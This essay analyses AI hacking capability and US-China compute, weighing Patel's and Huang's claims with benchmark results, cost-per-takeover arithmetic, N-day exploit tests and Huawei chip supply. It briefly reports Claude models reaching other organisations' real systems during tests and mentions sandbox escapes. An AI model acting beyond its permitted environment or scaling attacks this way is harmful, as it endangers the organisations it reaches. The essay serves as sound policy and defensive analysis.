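There is a little evidence from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. One case involved an early version of Opus 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so even weaker models could get into some real systems. However, four accidents are weak evidence of how often a deliberate attack would succeed.

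### Whether the claims were exaggerated

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities.

Epoch largely agreed with Anthropic on exploits. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had argued that the two models were about equally good. Epoch attributed this view partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum.

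It expressed less confidence that the model was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much running them.

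The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and reported four others that turned out not to be real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), by the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, describes a very different experience later in the year. After fixing all the bugs found with OpenAI's tool, the maintainer received 372 more reports from Anthropic's scanning service, with no false positives. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic had newer models by then and radare2 is a hobby project of more than a million lines that mostly one person looks after. The benefit of a better model probably depends a lot on how thoroughly people have already searched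 the code.

Epoch seems about right in its overall judgement that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws and a less certain one in finding them. The exploits matter more for Patel's purposes because he was worried about attackers.

### The models that came after

Other models soon caught up with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs that spring. By late July, four publicly released models whose developers kept the parameters private had completed it, the best of them in 7 of 10 runs, according to a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026). (The assessment was of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, which managed it once in ten.)

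Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Epoch called it modestly better than Mythos Preview at security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5 across the company's own security tests. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic reported that it was better still at finding flaws (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone but has safeguards against misuse for hacking. The April results are therefore a low estimate of what the best models could do by the end of the year.

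### A thousand AI hackers or a million

The cost of a run allows a rough test of Patel's claim that a million AI hackers would be far more dangerous than a thousand.

Anthropic ran its model on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, which turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be, so the realistic cost of finding it is closer to $20,000. That is still cheap for a flaw that let an attacker crash machines running one of the most carefully checked operating systems.

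Taking over a network costs more per run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens on its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. It estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. It gives no figure for Mythos Preview, but The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the model could cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would make a run about $425.

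If the runs are independent of each other, the expected number of successes is:

expected successes = (budget ÷ price per run) × success rate

With $100,000, an attacker could pay for about 235 runs of Mythos Preview. At the later version's success rate of 6 in 10, about 141 of those runs would end in a complete takeover, at roughly $710 per takeover. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack, so the price is equivalent to hiring that expert for about $35 an hour.

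| Model | Price per run | Runs for $100,000 | Completed runs reported by AISI | Success rate needed to match $710 per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, later version | about $425 (estimate) | 235 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Opus 4.6 | $85 | 1,176 | none | 12% |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 2,174 | none | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | about 84,000 | none | 0.17% |

The last row shows that DeepSeek V4-Pro would need to succeed only about once in 600 runs to be as cheap per takeover as Mythos Preview. A model with that success rate would fail ten times in a row 98% of the time, so ten failed runs can't rule out that rate.

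Even so, it may well be impossible. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 on average, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older, weaker Claude model. If a model gets stuck because it lacks some skill, 84,000 copies of it will probably get stuck in the same place. AISI could not tell from the runs whether the models lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

A simple calculation supports Patel's claim for a model that sometimes succeeds. A thousand runs of Mythos Preview would cost about $425,000 and take over about 600 networks like the simulated one. A million runs would cost $425 million and take over about 600,000. A large government could afford either. But these are the prices an American company charges its customers, and a Chinese agency using its own model would need enough chips to run it.

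More chips would also let an attacker finish sooner. If each run took a day, a thousand copies would need almost three years to do what a million could do in one day. The owners of those networks could fix many vulnerabilities in that time.

Speed matters even after a flaw is public, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. With enough copies of the model, an attacker could try this on every important patch as soon as it came out.

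An attacker can also use extra computing power to let each copy work for longer, which makes harder tasks possible. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could reliably complete tasks that would take a human expert roughly 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens extended this to roughly 14 hours.

More running time can make up for a weaker model. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, but that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Both findings support Patel's view that any additional compute helps.

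### Where more copies stop helping

Copies add much less when they all work on the same software, because they keep finding the same obvious flaws. In the Firefox test, the 181 successful runs mostly used the same two. Giving each agent its own file reduces the repetition, but a program has a limited number of files and flaws. A million runs on OpenBSD would cost up to $20 million and would almost certainly not find a thousand times as many serious flaws as the first thousand did.

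An attacker may not need many copies of the model. An exploit is a piece of software, so once one copy has written it, the attacker can use it against everyone who runs the vulnerable program. For a flaw in a popular browser, a thousand copies could therefore be nearly as dangerous as a million. The larger number matters more when every target is set up differently and an intruder has to find a separate way through each network.

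Splitting the work among many copies does not always speed it up either. AISI found that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens. Thirty separate attempts of a million tokens each would use as much computing power as one long attempt, but none would finish. Some defences also withstand repeated attempts. Several thousand scans did not produce a remote exploit for Linux, and there is no particular reason to think several thousand more with the same model would have.

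A large attack is also easier to notice. The simulated networks did not respond to suspicious behaviour, but a million agents breaking into real ones would set off many alarms, and defenders who caught one agent could warn others and patch the flaw it had used. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden, as spies usually do, might run far fewer copies than it could. The attacker would also need people or more agents to make use of what the copies stole. The harm would therefore grow more slowly than the number of copies, though nobody has measured by how much.

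Defenders can also use more copies, but they run short of people sooner than attackers do. An attacker can test an exploit by running it and needs only one that works. A defender has to confirm each flaw, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Anthropic said in October that a shortage of people to check findings was its main constraint. The radare2 project's rules call for fixing any known vulnerability within 24 hours, and pancake received all 372 reports in a single email at one in the morning.

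## Whether China could train such a model without Nvidia's newest chips

Much of Huang's case depends on his claim that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on a "mundane" amount of compute and that China already had plenty. People can check this at least roughly, unlike most of what the two men argued about.

### What it took to train Mythos Preview

Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train Mythos. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated, based on Anthropic's total compute, that it was around 10²⁷ FLOP, or a billion billion billion steps of arithmetic. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which reports his guess, found no reliable estimate but notes that 10²⁷ is about what the long-run growth in the size of training runs would predict. The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

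Researchers often count compute in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that came out in 2022. An H100 can do up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The later H200 does the same amount of arithmetic but has more and faster memory. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of their peak speed.

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

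A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 73 days on 200,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic could use about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and over a million a year later. The run would have taken up about a fifth of that later total. A run of that size is fairly ordinary for a leading American developer but large by most other standards. In February 2025, the largest AI data centre in the world had 200,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

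Huang's argument about the type of chip was stronger. He said China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and Anthropic had done this. Roughly half of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 came from Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does about two-thirds as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. Amazon had put about 700,000 of them in a campus in Indiana, mainly or entirely for Anthropic. Nobody outside the companies knows whether Anthropic trained Mythos Preview there, but the model probably did not depend on Nvidia's newest chips.

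Developers test their designs and data on many smaller models before the final training run. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a programme's total compute. On that basis, a Chinese developer trying to repeat Anthropic's work would need roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total.

### How much compute China has

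China as a whole had more compute than Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total, so the total was about two million.

At 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips could do 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 37 days. A tenth of them could do it in about a year. The Chinese government probably had enough compute to train a model of this size when Huang said it did, if it was determined to do so and could gather enough chips in one place.

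Gathering the chips would have been difficult because they belonged to many competing companies and were of many kinds. Cunningham points out that different Chinese designers' chips use different software, communication systems and number formats, so a developer can't easily combine them for one closely coordinated run. Chinese data centres were also fairly small. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia had 19,000 H100-equivalents in the month before the interview and 81,000 by August. Another site in the region, possibly used by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has about 123,000, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

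Much of China's supply was American technology, so Huang's claim that China had enough chips was partly about Nvidia's own products. When he told Patel that "chips exist in China", smuggled chips provided perhaps a third of the country's compute, and Chinese companies had bought others legally. They also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which estimates of the compute inside China leave out.

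Epoch AI found from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That gives China about a seventh as much as the United States, so Patel's "one tenth" was close, though a little low. Customs records can miss smuggled chips, in which case the real gap would be smaller.

Huang's claim that China had plenty of compute was reasonable only because his "100x" figure for America's lead was far too high. If China's two million H100-equivalents were a tenth of the world's total, America had about 14 million, or seven times as many. If America's lead had been 100x, China would have had only 140,000. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would then have taken China more than three months, even if nobody in the country used AI for anything else, and the whole programme would have taken about 17 months.

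### What Huawei can make

Huang also said that China could make its own AI chips, in addition to those it already had. As evidence, he cited Huawei's record year and told Patel that the company had shipped millions of chips, "way more than Anthropic has."

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million of its own. Even if all of Huawei's had been 910Cs, its best chip that year, they would have equaled about 630,000 H100s. Anthropic alone had the equivalent of over a million, so Huang's comparison with Anthropic was wrong in terms of computing power. His "millions" was probably too high for one year's output, though not absurd, since SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had expected Huawei to be able to make that many in 2025.

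Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at most. Google's chips widen the gap between the countries further. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

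The main limit on Huawei is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch worked out its estimate for 2026 from the memory Huawei could get for each type of chip:

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

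Only about one chip in six would have Chinese HBM. Huang's remark that HBM2 was plentiful fairly described April 2026, but the supply came largely from Samsung. Chinese companies had stockpiled some 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Many of the processors in the 910C also came from abroad. Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company.

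SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. But if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, it would still produce only around 1% as much compute as Nvidia through 2028. Of the published estimates, this one is closest to Huang's hundredfold lead, and it is evidence against the idea that Nvidia's chips are easy to replace.

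SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, is harder to pin down because SMIC does not publish it. The basic relationship is simple, though. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area of the chip)

An example from Epoch assumes that 70% of small smartphone processors, with an area of 137 square millimetres, work when made. At the same defect rate, about 18% of processors the size of those in Huawei's 910C would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones in the 950. This difference is probably why Huawei chose to shrink the processor, as it had relied on TSMC for many of the large ones and now had to depend much more on SMIC.

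### Using more chips in place of better ones

Huang replied that China could use more chips. The table compares Nvidia's H200 with Huawei's 910C. The 910C figures for arithmetic performance come from SemiAnalysis, those for memory from Epoch, and those for power use from Cunningham. The power figures include the surrounding equipment.

| | Nvidia H200 | Huawei 910C | 910C as a share of the H200 |
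|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 989 | about 780 | 79% |
| 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 1,979 | no direct support; about 780 using 16-bit | 39% |
| Memory | 141 GB | 128 GB | 91% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 67% |
| Power per chip | about 1,450 W | about 1,440 W | 99% |

Patel's estimate of a half to a third is about right for a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek does, because the 910C can't do that arithmetic directly. The estimate is too low for 16-bit training and for memory.

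Taking Patel's range as it stands, the sum for replacing 100,000 H200s looks like this:

| | If a 910C is half as good | If it is a third as good |
|---|---|---|
| 910Cs needed | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Share of all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 | 25% | 38% |
| Share of the 910Cs expected in 2026 | 47% | 70% |
| Power needed (the H200s need about 145 MW) | about 290 MW | about 430 MW |

Huang was right that electricity would not be much of an obstacle. Epoch projects that the site ByteDance may be using will reach 700 megawatts in 2027. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the energy company Envision said in August 2026 it had finished a campus in the same city that could hold up to a million accelerators. The size of the campus also lends some support to Huang's remark about empty data centres, although it had only just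 opened.

Huang suggested that China could use four or ten times as many chips, but it doesn't have enough chips to do that. Huawei could replace a sale of 100,000 H200s, but that would take at least a quarter of its annual production, and Chinese companies already have uses for those chips. Almost all of the computing power sold would therefore add to China's total.

Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300, the most powerful version of the Blackwell generation, does eight to ten times as much useful training work as Huawei's Ascend 910C or 950DT. Replacing 100,000 GB300s would therefore take 800,000 to a million Ascends, at least as many as Huawei made in 2025. For inference, Cunningham puts the ratio at only three to five, because running a model depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

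Huang also argued that the manufacturing process mattered less than Patel thought. He said transistors had improved by only about 75% between Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell, but Blackwell was 50 times better overall. He attributed the rest of the gain to chip design, system design and software. Chinese engineers can make improvements like these too, but Nvidia will also keep making them, and it will have a better manufacturing process. Epoch expects that process to fit about twice as many transistors as China's into the same area until at least 2030, and thinks Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's.

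### Networks and software

The best evidence for Huang's view of hardware is Huawei's networking. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips to work as one machine. SemiAnalysis calculated that it could do almost twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's comparable system of 72 Blackwell chips. Each 910C was only a third as powerful as a Blackwell, but Huawei used five times as many chips. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that people who compare single chips miss this, and that Huawei is competing with whole systems.

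Epoch agrees that this is where Huawei is most competitive, but it is more cautious about Huawei's plan to join up to 8,192 chips in one system by the end of 2026. In a group that large, messages between distant chips have to share connections, which can become congested. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how much this slows the system down.

Software has been a more serious weakness. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In 2026 DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DTs at a new data centre, about half of what Epoch expects Huawei to make that year. It intended to run its models on them and had no plans to use them for training, according to TechNode (2026).

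Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, had more success. It announced in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham found the claim plausible. The chips were probably Huawei's older 910Bs or something similar, and the final training run would have taken about 33 days. Meituan said it never had to restart training from an earlier version of the model, which would be impressive on so many chips.

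So China can train a very large model on its own hardware. But LongCat took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute guessed for Mythos Preview, and it performed about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Epoch AI had predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training but could use Chinese ones at extra cost if they had to.

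Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 950DTs could do the final training run for a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be about 42 times as large. On the same assumptions, it would take more than ten months using all 320,000 of the 950DTs that Epoch expects for 2026. That is possible, but it would leave none of those chips for anything else, and most of them did not exist when Huang was speaking.

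### Doing more with less compute

All of this assumes that a Chinese developer would need as much compute as Anthropic. Huang's best argument against this assumption was that most advances in AI came from better algorithms, and that China's "army" of researchers was its real advantage.

LongCat shows how large the savings can be. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it has many specialised parts and uses only a few of them at a time. Of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion are active for each token. A common rule of thumb gives the compute for training as

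training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meituan used over 35 trillion tokens, so training took 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. If every parameter had been active, training would have taken 33 times as much compute.

Kimi K3 supports Huang's argument better because it is a more capable model. Cunningham estimates that its main training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack, once in ten runs. If both figures are roughly right, Moonshot reached part of Mythos Preview's capability with about a fortieth of the compute. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it used, so Cunningham assumed the same amount as for LongCat. The estimate also leaves out the further training that made the model good at such tasks. Even if the estimate is several times too low, China had many times the compute needed to train a model like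 this.

That strongly supports the claim that China could train a dangerous model, but only weakly supports the claim that more chips would not help. American developers use mixture-of-experts designs too, and a developer with a more efficient method can use the compute it saves to train a better model. ChinaTalk also objected that finding better algorithms takes compute, since researchers have to try many ideas to find one that works.

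Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in December 2025 that their V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less compute. In leaked remarks to investors in July 2026, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had received about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Developers have some incentive to blame a chip shortage when their models fall behind, but they have also been willing to pay a great deal for more chips.

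### Thresholds and margins

Huang claimed that China had already passed the compute threshold for training such a model, and Patel claimed that any extra compute helped. These claims are more compatible than they sounded in the interview. At any given time, training a model with a certain ability takes a certain amount of compute, but that amount falls as algorithms improve, and a country with more compute reaches it sooner. A shortage of compute therefore mostly delays when a country can train such a model.

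If a follower has a fixed fraction of the leader's compute and has to wait for better algorithms to make up the difference, the delay is

delay in years = ln(ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's) ÷ ln(yearly fall in compute needed)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the yearly fall is a factor, such as 4 if the compute needed drops to a quarter each year. Researchers disagree about that factor. A 2024 study by Epoch AI and others found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that it was about 4.

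| | Compute needed falls 2.8-fold a year | Compute needed falls 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold deficit, as Patel suggested | 27 months | 20 months |
| Sevenfold deficit, as Epoch's shares imply | 23 months | 17 months |
| Tenfold deficit, but the follower's compute grows 2.6-fold a year | 14 months | 12 months |

The last row uses Epoch AI's figure for a year's growth in the world's AI compute. It is probably more realistic than the first two rows because Chinese companies keep buying and making chips while they wait, though their supply may not grow that fast.

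By the same formula, a sale that doubled China's compute would let it reach a given ability roughly six to eight months earlier, not counting any other growth. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said that a sale of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A sale of that size would roughly double the combined total of China's stock at the end of 2025 and Huawei's output for 2026.

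The effect of selling 100,000 H200s depends heavily on who buys them. The sale would increase the same total by only about 3%, which comes to between nine and twelve days, and Huang could fairly call that trivial. But a single developer that already had 100,000 H100-equivalents would double its compute by buying all the H200s, and might save the full six to eight months.

These delays are rough, and probably too long for Mythos Preview. The formula compares each side's total compute, but Anthropic had only a small part of America's. A Chinese developer that could gather enough chips might have no deficit to make up. A follower also knows that the goal is possible and can copy published methods. Kimi K3 completed its one simulated attack less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, much sooner than any figure in the table. However, one success in ten attempts does not show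 that it matched Mythos Preview.

Some of the errors instead overstate China's position. The formula gives the follower the same rate of algorithmic progress as the leader, which is too high if progress depends on having compute for experiments. It counts Huawei chips at their specified performance for training, though weak software and failures waste some of that capacity. It also measures only the time to reach a fixed level of ability. By the time a Chinese developer reached the level of Mythos Preview, American companies would have more capable models and would have used some of their compute to find and fix the flaws that such a model could exploit.

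## How long the American head start lasted and what it was used for

Patel valued a head start because American companies could use it to make important software more secure. The first developer to build a model with dangerous hacking abilities keeps it private and gives access to the people who maintain that software. They use it to find and fix flaws, so a rival who builds a similar model some months later has fewer to exploit.

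This works only if defenders can fix enough flaws in those months and the rival's model finds roughly the same ones. Anthropic's Firefox test gives some reason to expect that overlap, because Mythos Preview rarely gained full control once Anthropic had removed the two flaws it relied on most. If other models also find the easiest flaws first, fixing a few early could help a lot.

### Project Glasswing

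Anthropic put this plan into practice through Project Glasswing, which it announced with Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Google, the security company CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so the defenders' head start began before the announcement.

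Nvidia's place on the list means that Huang's own company was among the first to benefit from the head start Patel was defending.

At the launch, defenders had fixed less than 1% of the vulnerabilities the model had found. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that by September Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Patel's argument depends on how many vulnerabilities were fixed, which this figure doesn't measure.

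Anthropic's figures for open-source software suggest that fixing flaws went much more slowly than finding them. By October people had reviewed only about a fifth of the candidate flaws, and maintainers are unlikely to have patched many of the rest. Anthropic had more or less predicted this in April, when it wrote that defending the world's software might take years but that AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

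On 6 October Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into an expanded programme with three levels of access, open to any security professionals who qualify. By then, others outside the leading American laboratories also had a model of this kind.

### Patches and the patch gap

Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. Security researchers call a publicly known flaw an *N-day*, and the period between the release of a fix and its installation by users the *patch gap*.

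Experts used to need weeks to work backwards from a patch to an exploit, which gave users time to update. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in June, measured how much faster a model could do this.

Researchers first gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. For each patch, the model saw the change to the source code but not the private report describing the flaw. Within about 12 hours, it worked out how to trigger 14 of the flaws and wrote working exploits for eight. The first exploit took less than an hour. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, puts fixes in its public source code before it sends them to users, and the median delay for these patches was 19 days. An attacker with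 the model could therefore have had the first exploit about 18 days before users could install the fix.

Windows was a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Mythos Preview had to work from the compiled programs, and it still turned 8 of 21 patches into exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The test cost $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Microsoft had judged 14 of the 21 flaws unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but the model triggered 13 of them. One of Microsoft's faster update schedules takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

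The tests left out some of an attacker's work, such as finding targets and avoiding detection. The Firefox exploits attacked the JavaScript engine on its own, without the rest of the browser's defences, and the Windows exploits are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. Even so, Xiao and colleagues had automated the step that used to depend most on scarce experts.

Patel's argument therefore requires the head start to last until users have installed the patches. Publishing a patch was fairly safe in April, when very few people had such a model, but in the autumn anyone with a capable open-weight model could have used the same patch as a guide to the flaw it fixed. Factories and hospitals gain the least from a short head start because they often update their equipment only at fixed times. New software also brings new flaws, so defenders can never finish the work.

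### How far behind Chinese models were

China's leading developers mostly publish their models' weights, so researchers usually measure the lag by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. They find the closed model that performed about as well and compare release dates:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the closed model that performs about as well

In July 2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had released in mid-June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On AISI's simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put GLM-5.2's lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

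This figure measured how long Chinese developers had taken to match American models from the previous winter. Mythos Preview was a much bigger leap, and AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same leap. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it hadn't tried to maximize their performance.

The American testers reached much the same conclusion. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's hacking ability at about the level of Opus 4.6. One of its tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can, so this largely tests N-day attacks. The model earns points for 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to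 running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

In June, SecureWorld's *Alert* had reported that GLM-5.2 "Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding", citing the security company Semgrep and The Wall Street Journal. That report doesn't contradict the government results, since finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. But a reader of the headline could easily have thought the American lead was already gone.

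Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July, a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. America's CAISI and Britain's AISI assessed it jointly and found it clearly better than GLM-5.2. It completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in one run out of ten. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench but never reached the final stage, arbitrary code execution, at which an attacker can make the program run anything. The best American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. So Kimi K3 could occasionally take over a weakly defended network, but it was still far behind at writing exploits.

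### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's claim that the model was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but considerably worse at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark for finding flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. In a six-hour test of writing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

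Z.ai also copied part of Anthropic's approach by giving selected security partners the model first and holding back the weights for two weeks. The reporters Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Two weeks is very little time to patch anything, though. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them.

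Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and gave Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as their example. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its opinion needs checking against other tests.

Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 in October. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model at first scored only 3.8% on ExploitBench, far below its predecessor. The institute checked the records and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted anything to the grading program. The testers changed three settings, including whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and its score rose to 52.1%. A government tester could therefore have missed most of the model's ability because of how it set up the test.

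The table compares the ExploitBench results, with scores out of 16 converted to percentages. The last column gives the figures Z.ai published with its announcement.

| Model | CAISI | Japan's institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 21.0% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 32.6% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | about 61% (best of three tries) | 52.1% | 54.4% |
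| Mythos 5 | – | – | 78.0% |

On this test, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview. Its 61% from CAISI is a little high because CAISI counted the best of three tries, and its other two scores are slightly below Mythos Preview's 57.2%. Differences in set-up could explain gaps of this size, since the Japanese institute also scored Opus 4.8 more than five points lower than CAISI did.

GLM-5.3 did less well on the hardest part, achieving arbitrary code execution on 7 of the 41 flaws in the Japanese test. Kimi K3 achieved it on none, while the best American models had averaged 20 in July. Much of GLM-5.3's score came from partial exploits. The test also used V8 outside a real browser, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included information about these flaws.

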